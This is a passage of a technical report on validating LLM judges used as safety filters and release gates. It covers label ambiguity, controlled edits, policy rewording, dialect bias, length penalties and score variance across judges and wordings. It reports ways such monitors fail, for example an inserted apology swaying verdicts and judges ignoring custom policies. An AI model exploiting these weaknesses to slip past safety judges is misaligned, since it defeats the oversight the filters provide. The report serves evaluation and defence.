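The first version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, works through one case in detail, the toxicity of online comments. The existing labels combined "not toxic" and "hard to say". The researchers didn't know how many of the raters who gave this combined label would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several assumptions. If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the human raters on whether to block a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral Small agreed 6% of the time. If 30% would have, the figures were 55% for Sonnet and 84% for Mistral Small. Sonnet had higher agreement with the majority label under both assumptions.

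This result is no reason to prefer Mistral Small. We would expect the same jump from 6% to 84% from a judge that calls nearly every comment toxic, and such a judge would be useless as a filter. The result is better evidence that which judge scores higher can depend on what the human label means, and that this meaning may not be clear from the labels alone.

The same paper used simulations to find which improvements matter most. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than changing the form or the measure of agreement. With a single rating per item, the decision to allow or block differed from what the whole population of raters would have decided in about 30% of cases. When the missing option was added to the form, one rating worked as well as three without it. Random mistakes by raters affected the choice between judges less than the researchers expected, because such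 mistakes lower every judge's score. They matter more for a gate, since they can shift the estimated harmful rate.

A developer therefore has to decide what its reference labels represent before collecting them. If the policy forbids working instructions for a nerve agent, the label should record what a chemist would conclude, even if ten laypeople disagree. If the policy forbids harassment, there may be no expert who can settle the question, and the label might record what share of people from the affected group consider the message harassing. The developer then has to choose how large that share must be for the filter to block the message. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cutoff as a policy decision. A filter that blocks a message when half of the raters object will make different mistakes from one that blocks it when a tenth do, even if the judge predicts the raters' answers perfectly.

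## Controlled edits to responses and safety policies

A judge can match the human labels on every response in a test set while relying on something other than harm. If nearly all the harmless responses open with an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will do well. More labels from the same set won't reveal the problem, because apologies and harmlessness occur together throughout the set. An experimenter can separate them by changing one feature of a response, such as the apology, leaving the rest alone, and running the judge again.

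If a cleaning guide says "Never mix bleach with ammonia," deleting the single word "never" turns the warning into dangerous advice, and a harmfulness classifier should change its verdict. Rewriting the whole guide in a friendlier tone should not change the verdict, because the advice is as safe as before even though nearly every word is different.

### Two conditions for a valid judge

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this into a test with two conditions. The verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and it must change when a small edit changes the correct verdict. They measure how often a judge meets each condition:

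*S* = P(*J*(*x*) = *J*(*Tx*)), over edits *T* that leave the correct verdict unchanged

*R* = P(*J*(*x*) ≠ *J*(*Tx*)), over edits *T* that change the correct verdict

Here *J*(*x*) is the judge's verdict on a text *x*, *Tx* is the edited text, and *S* is the judge's invariance. The paper calls *R* construct sensitivity, but this report calls it responsiveness because "sensitivity" can also mean the share of harmful outputs that a judge flags.

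Invariance and responsiveness mean little without each other. A judge that passes everything has perfect invariance and no responsiveness, while one that reverses its verdict after any change to the text has the opposite scores. An average would give both of these useless judges 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report the two scores as a pair. Most earlier studies of bias in judges had measured only invariance.

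Controlled edits provide evidence that differences in harmfulness cause the differences in verdicts, which is Borsboom and colleagues' requirement for validity. They can't replace human labels, because even perfect scores on both conditions don't show that the verdicts are right. A judge that got every label backwards would also keep its verdict when it should and change it when it should.

The policy determines which edits should change the verdict. Adding insults to a bread recipe should change it if the policy covers harassment, but not if the policy covers only weapons. Some edits make a text more dangerous without changing the correct verdict, such as adding a second working method to a response that already contained one. A judge that can only answer "harmful" or "harmless" should give the same verdict on both versions.

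### Small changes that judges miss

Chen and colleagues tested judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, which a one-word edit can change. They made two kinds of edits. Scope edits widened what a claim covered, for example from one river basin to all basins. Strength edits made the claim more certain about the same cases, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially".

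One family of language models wrote the edits, another checked them, and models from other families served as judges, so that no model assessed its own work. Three human annotators determined which edits changed the claim by independently labeling all 478 sentence pairs, without knowing which sentence had been edited. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the correct verdict and 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it.

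The seven judges came from seven companies and were mostly small, cheap models. Each gave a graded score, and the researchers chose a cutoff for each judge that kept its invariance at 0.90 or above. At those cutoffs, invariance averaged 0.945 but responsiveness averaged only 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of these changes, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9%.

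The judges responded to 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits, a difference of 12.1 percentage points (bootstrap interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges responded to scope edits more often, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.3 points. Response rates differed more between individual types of edits, from 44.5% for edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", to 21.0% for those that removed a hedge. Removing the conditions under which a result held counts as a strength edit, yet judges responded to it more often than to two of the four types of scope edits. The division into scope and strength is therefore a fairly rough guide to which edits judges miss.

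These numbers are not error rates for harm. The test used single scientific sentences, and requiring an invariance of 0.90 lowers responsiveness, because a cutoff that makes a judge less likely to change its verdict after unimportant edits also makes it less likely to change after important ones. But similar edits can matter a great deal for safety. For example, deleting the daily limit from advice about a painkiller is much like deleting a condition from a scientific claim. A developer could test its own judge with such edits and have pharmacists, rather than general annotators, decide which ones make the advice dangerous.

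### How an invalid judge can agree with people

Agreement with human labels can hide these failures if the labels are easy to predict from superficial features. Chen and colleagues trained simple models on features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters, then used them to predict which of two answers was labeled as preferred in public datasets. The models were right on 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper gives this range for five datasets, but it covers only four because one has no pairs.

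The highest figure, 67.4%, was for human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers. In RewardBench, another of the sets, the designers tried to prevent judges from succeeding by choosing the longer answer. The shorter answer is now preferred in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge can beat chance by always choosing it.

This doesn't prove that judges use such shortcuts. A judge that reproduces 90% of the labels in a set where superficial features predict 67% must be using something else as well. But the right baseline for its 90% is 67%, not the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues propose reporting a label set's *validation power*, which is human agreement with the labels minus the agreement achieved by a model that uses superficial features. If the difference is close to zero, even excellent agreement with the labels doesn't show whether the judge understood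 the answers.

A safety judge can agree closely with human labels while relying only on whether a response opens with an apology. Suppose a test set contains 500 harmful and 500 harmless responses. Most of the harmless ones are refusals, so 90% of them open with an apology, compared with 5% of the harmful ones. A judge that flags every response without an apology matches the human labels on 92.5% of the set, with a kappa of 0.85. But it would pass every harmful answer from a model that apologizes before complying and flag every harmless answer from a model that never apologizes.

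Real judges have shown a milder form of this fault. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of responses to 576 safety-related prompts and changed nothing else. They asked 11 judges whether the original or the apologetic copy was safer, or if the two were tied. A tie was the right answer, since both contained the same material. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points (wins minus losses), and eight other judges preferred it by at least 39. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, while the smaller Command R preferred the original by 49 points.

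In a more realistic test, the researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses and had the judges compare them with another model's. This changed the share of comparisons the first model won by up to 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two responses changed it by up to 29 points, and rewording responses to be longer without changing their meaning changed it by under 2.5 points. Judges that agreed more with people weren't reliably less affected by such changes. Combining several judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

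These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges. A gate that labels each response separately also avoids order effects. The apology is irrelevant only if the policy is about content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people rate how fully a model complied, and an apology might reasonably lower the score on that scale.

The effect of such a bias on a release gate also depends on how often each model's outputs contain the feature. Suppose an apology lowers the judge's chance of flagging a harmful response by 20 percentage points. If 10% of the old model's harmful responses contain an apology and 30% of the new model's do, the judge's sensitivity is 4 points lower on the new model (0.20 × (0.30 − 0.10)). If apologies are equally common in both models' harmful responses, the bias lowers the judge's sensitivity equally for both.

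### Rewriting the policy

With a prompted judge, an experimenter can also edit the policy and leave the response unchanged. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using 500 records of agents' work from two public benchmarks. They rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning by restructuring sentences, substituting equivalent phrases ("is prohibited from" for "must not") or moving the exceptions to the front. All three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved the policy's scope, exceptions, burden of proof and three other properties.

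Judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical inputs. Weng and colleagues therefore ran the judges several times with the original policy and subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed between those runs from the rate at which they changed after a policy rewrite. They also replaced a strict version of the policy with a lenient one, which *should* change verdicts.

| Judge | Changed on identical reruns | Extra changes after equivalent rewrites | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
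|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Equivalent rewrites had a statistically significant effect on Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. The paper's headline figure is 9.1%, for DeepSeek when the exceptions were moved to the front, but its detailed results include a higher figure of 10.4%, for Gemini when only the sentence structure changed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model among the five, showed no extra changes.

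Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes in policy "with comparable strength". Their own figures don't support that. For every judge, the move from strict to lenient changed at least four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did. Of the 516 verdicts that changed, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should have. (This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a judge that passed everything under the lenient policy would also have changed only in the right direction.)

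Even the smaller effect is large enough to matter at a gate. If rewording a policy changes 3.6% of verdicts, mostly in the same direction, the flagged rate moves by more than the 1.5% pass mark in the earlier example. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases, which probably increased the effect. But on clear cases, the extra changes still ranged from 2.7% to 6.5% for the four smaller judges.

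A changed verdict shows that the wording affects the judge's decision, but it doesn't show which wording leads to the right one. In an example the paper uses to illustrate failure, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request. The judge first called the record unsafe, then called it safe after the exceptions were moved, so the rewrite seems to have corrected a mistake.

The paper also classes 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict changes as unreasonable, because they occurred on clear cases after equivalent rewrites. But GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than on identical reruns, so those changes are probably noise rather than reactions to wording. The paper's proposed Judge Card, a template for reporting such results, includes the percentage of unreasonable changes in its overall score.

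Results for one policy may not apply to another. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording the first policy and the most affected by rewording a second one. A developer therefore has to run the test on the policy it uses.

### Judges that keep their own policy

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges policies that conflicted with what the judges had probably learned in training. One policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe, so asking where to find resources on self-harm would violate it. Human annotators had recorded the topic and severity of every prompt, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under each policy.

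On a set of 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed an average of 5%, and their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. When the researchers removed the ordinary policy, accuracy changed by no more than about two points. Agreement with human labels under a conventional policy is therefore no evidence that a judge applied the policy, since it might have given the same verdicts without one.

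The judges could often apply the unusual rules when the task didn't mention safety. When Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but asked them to sort the same prompts into "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often, though still not often enough. The words "safe" and "unsafe" apparently trigger a standard learned in training that the written policy only partly overrides. Most judges also correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, but the Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya still misjudged 15% to 45% of the prompts that were harmful in the ordinary sense but unrelated to sports.

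The judges did use new information when they had no fixed judgment. The researchers wrote 194 English prompts containing slang or references to events after July 2024. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, by 0.06. An irrelevant explanation did not noticeably lower it.

Judges changed far fewer verdicts in the experiment by Alloula and colleagues than in the one by Weng and colleagues, probably because a lenient policy only asks a judge to be less strict in general, while Alloula and colleagues asked for the opposite verdict on particular topics. The studies also used different material. Most of the tests by Alloula and colleagues had judges assess users' prompts, though they found a similar pattern on 1,000 model responses.

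Some resistance to strange policies may be desirable, since an attacker who can edit the judge's instructions shouldn't be able to make it approve everything. But this resistance undermines the main practical advantage of a prompted judge, which is that a developer can change the policy by editing text. After such an edit, the developer should check the judge on items whose correct verdict has changed. For example, if the new policy allows nurses to ask about lethal doses, a test set with no questions from nurses will show the same high agreement as before, even if the judge still flags every nurse who asks.

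### Equal harm, different verdicts

A judge can also treat equally harmful texts differently depending on who wrote them. Educational testers call the equivalent problem in exams *differential item functioning*. A question has this problem if people of equal ability, but from different groups, have different chances of answering it correctly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, expresses it as a difference in the probability of a correct answer between groups with the same ability. For a safety judge, harmfulness takes the place of ability:

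P(flag | harmfulness, group A) ≠ P(flag | harmfulness, group B)

The groups might be speakers of two dialects, writers in two languages, or men and women. Comparing how often the judge flags each group isn't enough, because one group's texts may contain more harm. Equal flag rates can also hide unequal treatment, as in this invented example with 1,000 messages in each of two dialects:

| | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | All messages flagged |
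|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect A | 80 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 116 of 1,000 |
| Dialect B | 40 of 50 | 76 of 950 | 116 of 1,000 |

The judge flags 11.6% of messages in each dialect. But it flags 8% of the harmless messages in dialect B and only 4% of those in dialect A, so a harmless message in dialect B is twice as likely to be blocked.

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, a standard method in testing, first sorts people by ability, usually with their total score as a stand-in, and then compares the groups within each level. A developer can sort messages by harmfulness instead. At level *k*, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of flagged and passed messages in dialect B, *c* and *d* the same numbers for dialect A, and *n* the total. The combined odds ratio is

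α = Σ(*a*ₖ*d*ₖ / *n*ₖ) / Σ(*b*ₖ*c*ₖ / *n*ₖ)

A value of 1 means no overall difference. Here α is 1.8, so the odds of a flag are 1.8 times as high for a message in dialect B as for an equally harmful one in dialect A. The developer should also look at each level separately, because if the judge flagged more of dialect B's harmless messages but fewer of its harmful ones, the two differences could cancel and give a value near 1.

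It is hard to know which messages are equally harmful. If human labelers share the judge's bias against a dialect, their labels will hide it. Labelers from the affected group may give different ratings, as people with disabilities did in *DisaBench*. Controlled edits avoid this problem by comparing two versions of the same message. Someone fluent in both dialects rewrites the message from one into the other, and other speakers confirm that the meaning and tone are unchanged. Any difference in the judge's verdicts then comes from the dialect.

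The four studies of edits described above don't make this comparison. Alloula and colleagues covered five languages but used prompts written separately in each, so a difference in accuracy between, say, Korean and French could come from the prompts themselves.

The groups in the Stanford chapter are families of AI models taking a test. At a release gate, the most important way to group responses is also by the model that wrote them, and the same procedure can show whether a judge favors one model's outputs.

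### Correcting scores for length

If an irrelevant feature affects scores, a developer can try to subtract its effect. OpenAI does this for HealthBench, a test in which a model grades answers to health questions against a list of criteria. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts each score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by the length of the answer in characters:

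adjusted score = original score − *c* × (length − 2,000) / 500

The penalty *c* is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for a harder version of it, and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions. The score of a 2,000-character answer does not change, and a shorter answer gains points.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench, GPT-5.5 originally scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, and GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9 with answers averaging 1,760. After adjustment, GPT-5.5 scores 56.5 and Astra 58.3.

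The effect is much larger for a model that writes long answers. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses the same procedure for a medical model whose answers on the harder version average about 4,100 characters. KMed-31B's adjusted score is 25, compared with 41 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the adjustment, KMed-31B scores about 42 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 39, so the adjustment turns a lead of about 3 points into a deficit of 16.

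This correction assumes that length beyond what the criteria reward has no value, that every extra character should be penalized equally, and that the same penalty is right for every model. OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers may be better when they add useful information. But the formula penalizes a list of symptoms that call for an ambulance at the same rate per character as padding.

*MDIA* (2026), a report by TietAI employees on their own medical system, gives some reason to doubt that the penalty should increase linearly with length. On HealthBench Professional, the system's answers averaged 0.47 (on a scale of 0 to 1) when they were under 2,000 characters, 0.68 between 2,000 and 3,000, and 0.71 between 4,000 and 5,000. However, different questions need answers of different lengths, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

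The company then told the system to write less, which cut the average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. The length-adjusted score rose from 0.617 to 0.627 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and fell from 0.677 to 0.659 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, both within the margin of error. The shorter answers reduced the length penalty by about 0.047, which implies that the unadjusted GPT-5.4 score fell by almost 0.04 and the smaller penalty more than offset the drop. The answers apparently lost some content that earned points under the criteria.

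A developer could apply the same kind of correction to a safety judge that flags long answers too often, but it would be riskier because a longer harmful answer may be more harmful if the extra text supplies steps that a shorter one leaves out. The developer would need to measure the effect of length alone by lengthening responses without adding new information.

### What edits cannot show

It is difficult to lengthen a sentence without changing its meaning. Chen and colleagues tried to pad sentences with neutral filler, but their model added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim sound better established. In a first batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought 67% had changed in meaning. Three revisions of the instructions did not fix this, but an automatic filter for such phrases reduced the figure to 11%. Even then, one annotator thought explanatory phrases changed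 the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never thought so. The researchers dropped both kinds of length edits, so their invariance score of 0.945 provides no evidence about length.

Dropping disputed edits makes the remaining results easier to interpret, but it also removes the hard cases. The responsiveness figures come from changes that most annotators recognized. A judge may do worse on changes that only a chemist would notice, and those may matter most for a filter against chemical weapons.

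Edited texts may also differ from what models write. Some models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* apologized for lacking documents and then answered anyway, so an apology followed by a complete harmful answer isn't entirely artificial. But a model that apologizes on its own may also give vaguer instructions or leave out a step, and the judge could score that response quite differently from one with only an inserted apology. A developer can mix edited responses with real ones and ask people to pick out the edited ones. If people can do this easily, the results may not apply to real outputs.

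Experimenters can only test features they have thought of. A judge may be unaffected by apologies, length and formatting but still pass any harmful answer written as a table of ingredients. Reading the responses on which the judge and human labelers disagree is a good way to find new edits to test, especially when the responses come from a model trained against a similar judge.

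## Repeated scoring and the sources of score variation

To get a score, a developer has to pick one wording of the judge's instructions, one model to act as judge and one set of test prompts. The generalization inference holds only if other reasonable choices would have produced much the same score. The developer can test this by scoring the same material again under different conditions and measuring how much the scores change.

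### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory, the older approach, treats a score as a true value plus a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates the error by source. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies this theory to human and language model scoring of a Chinese language exam.

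The developer first decides what it wants to measure, which the theory calls the object of measurement. Any condition that could have been different is a facet, such as the judge model or the wording of its instructions. Suppose the object is a single response, and one judge scores every response from 0 (harmless) to 10 (very harmful) under each of several equivalent wordings. The score of response *r* under wording *w* is then

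*X*ᵣ𝓌 = μ + νᵣ + ν𝓌 + νᵣ𝓌

Here μ is the overall average, νᵣ is how far the response lies above or below it, and ν𝓌 is how strict the wording is with all responses. The remainder, νᵣ𝓌, covers a wording that is unusually strict with one particular response, plus random differences between runs. These parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

σ²(*X*) = σ²ᵣ + σ²𝓌 + σ²ᵣ𝓌

An invented example with three responses and three wordings shows how to estimate each part:

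| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Response B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Response C | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Wording 3 is two points stricter than wording 1 on average, but response B gets its highest score under wording 2. The squared remainders after subtracting the row and column effects add up to 6, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) gives σ²ᵣ𝓌 = 1.5. The wording averages (4, 5 and 6) have a variance of 1, but that includes a third of σ²ᵣ𝓌, or 0.5, so σ²𝓌 = 0.5. The response averages have a variance of 9, and subtracting the same 0.5 leaves σ²ᵣ = 8.5.

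A score from one wording therefore has an error variance of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, or a typical error of 1.4 points. Averaging over *n* wordings divides the error variance by *n*. With four wordings it falls to 0.5 and the typical error to 0.7 points. The dependability coefficient, Φ = σ²ᵣ / (σ²ᵣ + error variance), rises from 0.81 to 0.94. Halving the typical error again would take 16 wordings. (A real study would also need far more than three responses.)

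If the developer only wants to rank the responses, the strictness of a wording doesn't matter, because it shifts every score by the same amount. The error variance for one wording is then 1.5. A filter compares each score with a fixed threshold, so differences in strictness also count as error and the variance is 2.

Separating random differences between runs from the rest of the remaining score variation requires running the judge several times on identical input. This fails if the repeats return stored answers. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), the service that relayed requests to the judges at first returned identical copies of earlier answers for 99.8% of the repeats. If no one had noticed, the judges would have seemed almost perfectly consistent.

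### From one response to a whole model

At a release gate, the object of measurement is the model. The test prompts, which for a filter are part of the item it judges, become another facet, because the developer wants to know how the model behaves on comparable prompts too. Anand gives the error variance for comparing models that answered the same prompts and had the same judges:

σ²(error) = σ²ₘₚ/*n*ₚ + σ²ₘⱼ/*n*ⱼ + σ²ₘₚⱼ/(*n*ₚ*n*ⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(*n*ₚ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ)

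The subscripts stand for models (*m*), prompts (*p*), judges (*j*), runs (*r*) and random noise (*e*). The second term comes from judges being stricter with some models than with others. It doesn't depend on the number of prompts, so if a judge is too lenient with one model's polite style, scoring 10,000 prompts will measure the resulting bias very precisely but won't reduce it.

Errors that cancel out when two models are compared still affect a comparison with a fixed pass mark. For example, the judge may be strict with every model, or the set of prompts may happen to provoke more harm than usual.

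Anand estimated these variances from about 350,000 scores that nine judges gave to chatbot answers. The answers came from 42 systems (14 models, each in three configurations) and covered general material rather than safety. With one judge, the reliability of the comparison could not exceed 0.60, below the conventional 0.80, even with unlimited questions from MT-Bench. But three of the nine judges were a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate, and excluding them raises the limit to just under 0.80. Replacing a generic scoring guide with MT-Bench's own had a similar effect. There is always some limit, but its level depends on the judges and the instructions.

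Asking judges to choose the better of two answers, instead of scoring each one, raised the limit to 0.986. It also introduced a new bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Such comparisons can support a claim that one model is safer than another, but they can't show whether either model meets a pass mark.

### What a small interval covers

Suppose a developer reports that 13.3% of a model's responses to 400 test prompts were harmful, with a 95% interval from 10.0% to 16.6%. The interval comes from the usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It describes how much the rate would vary with another 400 comparable prompts, scored by the same judge with the same instructions. It does not include the variation from using a different judge or rewording the instructions.

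In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' responses to the 400 HarmBench requests under 12 sets of instructions. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 13.3% under one set and 37.5% under another, for the same responses. The 95% confidence interval around the 37.5% runs from 32.8% to 42.2%, far above 13.3%. Some of the instructions asked the judge to check each claim separately or to act as an expert, but differences in phrasing alone moved DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

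Averaged over the six models, the harmful rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6% across the 12 sets of instructions. Copyright requests seem to explain most of this spread. They made up a quarter of the requests, and their rate varied by 39.6 points, enough to account for about 10 of the 12 points. The rate for chemical and biological weapons varied by 4.3 points, which could still decide a release when the pass mark is 1.5%. DeepSeek had the highest rate under every set of instructions, while models with similar rates changed order. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the experiment which instructions were best.

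In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured the sources of variation in safety scores for 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, using three judges and five wordings. Differences in the judges' overall strictness contributed 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Disagreements between judges about particular responses contributed 16.7%, and differences in how the same wording affected each judge contributed 12.4%. The average effect of wording contributed less than 0.5%.

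That last figure seems to contradict Zhang's results, perhaps because a wording that makes one judge stricter may make another more lenient. These effects cancel in an average across judges but remain when there is only one judge. The estimate for judges is also rough because it is based on only three.

In this study and a second one on political text, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included all sources of variation. For the safety test, Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Running every combination eight times would cost far more and reduce the error only a little further.

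More test prompts can make the usual confidence interval more misleading, because it narrows around the result for one judge and one wording. In Messing's simulation of chatbot answer comparisons, 95% confidence intervals based on 2,000 comparisons contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. An interval based only on rerunning the same prompts contains that average even less often, because it also leaves out variation from the choice of prompts.

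### Statistics from one judge and one prompt

Several reliability statistics used in testing need only one round of scoring and no correct labels, which makes them attractive to developers who are short of time. Zhu examined three of them, including KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, which was 0.52 for both the judge's labels and the correct labels.

Zhu built 210 answers to 15 science questions. Each answer contained a random selection of the ten statements on that question's checklist, and Zhu usually replaced the missing ones with similar-sounding but different statements. In an answer about refrigerators, the judge correctly rejected a sentence saying that evaporation releases heat into the interior, but then gave credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. The judge's output was unusable for 30 answers, which left 180.

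The formula shows why the result says so little about the judge:

KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)/*s*²)

*K* is the number of checklist statements, *p*ⱼ is the share of answers that get credit for statement *j*, and *s*² is the variance of the total marks. In the terms of generalizability theory, the answers and the statements vary but the judge and its instructions are fixed, so there is no judge variance to estimate. If the judge gives too much credit to certain answers, those answers look better, and if it gives too much credit on one statement, that statement looks easier. No later calculation can separate these errors from real differences in answer quality or statement difficulty.

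The close match is partly a coincidence. Random errors at the judge's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered in particular questions and answers, which raised it again. A judge can therefore look more consistent because it repeats a mistake.

The choice of answers matters much more. In Zhu's simulations, it alone moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A simulated judge that got 10% of its marks wrong had a KR-20 of 0.45, while one that got 20% wrong had 0.46 because the answers it marked varied more. By the same logic, a safety judge would tend to look more reliable on a set of obvious refusals and obviously harmful answers than on a set of borderline cases.

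The formula for the dependability index at a pass mark λ shows why it isn't the probability of a correct decision:

Φ(λ) = E[(μₐ − λ)²] / E[(*X* − λ)²]

Here μₐ is an answer's expected score over all comparable checklist statements, and *X* is its observed score. The index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, so it tends to rise when answers' scores are far from the mark.

The third statistic, Livingston-Lewis accuracy, estimates the probability that a pass or fail decision would match the result from a much larger pool of checklist statements, not the probability that the decision is correct. At a pass mark of five statements, it was 0.81 for the judge and slightly lower, at 0.78, for the correct marks. The judge's actual rate of correct decisions was 0.93.

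Zhu matches each question a developer might ask to the quantity that answers it:

| Question | Quantity that answers it | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the judge's pass-or-fail decision right? | Accuracy against correct labels | Correct labels |
| Is the judge too lenient or too strict, and where? | Rates of both kinds of error for each checklist statement | Correct labels |
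| Do decisions depend on how the instructions are worded? | Variance between wordings | The same responses scored under several wordings |
| Do the checklist statements rank responses consistently? | KR-20 | One round of scoring |
| Would a pass survive a different sample of statements? | Livingston-Lewis accuracy and consistency | One round of scoring |

Rerunning the judge can't replace a study of wordings, because a judge that always returns the same verdict on the same input would score perfectly on reruns even if its verdicts depended on the wording. Zhu simulated a study of such a judge with 210 responses and three wordings, and the study detected the effect of wording. The results were imprecise with only three wordings, since the dependability coefficient averaged 0.87 but mostly fell between 0.67 and 0.99 in single studies. Zhu hasn't run this study with a real judge.

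None of this is safety data, and Zhu tested only one judge, so the error rates don't carry over to safety classifiers. The argument about missing variance still applies because it follows from the design of the study. Zhu's proposals for what developers should disclose come up again in the section on safety reports.

### Six judges on translated and paraphrased responses

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, varied the response and the judge. They had GPT-4o mini answer 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as estimating a named person's credit score, and 56 requests involving violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. They translated the requests and answers from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu, and had GPT-4o mini write ten paraphrases of each answer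 in the first group.

Six judges answered yes or no to six questions about each response, including whether it was safe, whether it refused and whether it gave enough warnings. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with any number of raters. These are the results for the question about safety, with raw agreement in brackets:

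| Comparison | Regulated advice | Violence, crime and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge with itself, across six languages | 0.09 to 0.58 (80% to 100%) | 0.37 to 0.80 (85% to 97%) |
| Each judge with itself, across paraphrases | 0.08 to 0.65 (78% to 99%) | Not tested |
| Six judges with each other, by language | −0.04 to −0.01 (74% to 79%) | 0.42 to 0.61 (90% to 92%) |

On regulated advice, the judges agreed with each other no more than chance would predict, and most weren't reliably consistent with themselves either. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed an English response that predicted a woman's credit score without any explanation, but called the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the second verdict. Judges also disagreed about whether responses handled cultural details properly, even in the violence group, where their alphas on that question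 were close to zero.

The better safety results for violence are only weak evidence that the judges would recognize real instructions for violence. GPT-4o mini mostly refused requests about violence or gave standard disclaimers, so the judges often only had to recognize a refusal.

Some of the inconsistency may also come from the edits. The paraphrases included more confident and more cautious versions of the same advice, and a cautious version might actually be safer. The judges ran at their default settings, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues, unlike Weng and colleagues, didn't measure how often verdicts changed on identical input. One set of published figures seems to contain a copying error, because the agreement between judges on regulated advice is identical for French and Farsi on all six questions.

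### Consistently wrong

GPT-4o mini gave every response in the regulated-advice group the same safety verdict in all six languages. That is perfect consistency, but a judge that returned the same verdict regardless of the input would also achieve it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 differed most from the other judges, matching them only 45% of the time. It called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. Yet it was the most consistent of the six judges across paraphrases. The judges' instructions listed "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences" as an example of unsafe content, so Haiku may have been the only judge that followed them. If so, the majority was consistently wrong. The study has no correct labels to show which judges were right, but it does show why neither consistency nor a majority vote can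 replace human labels.

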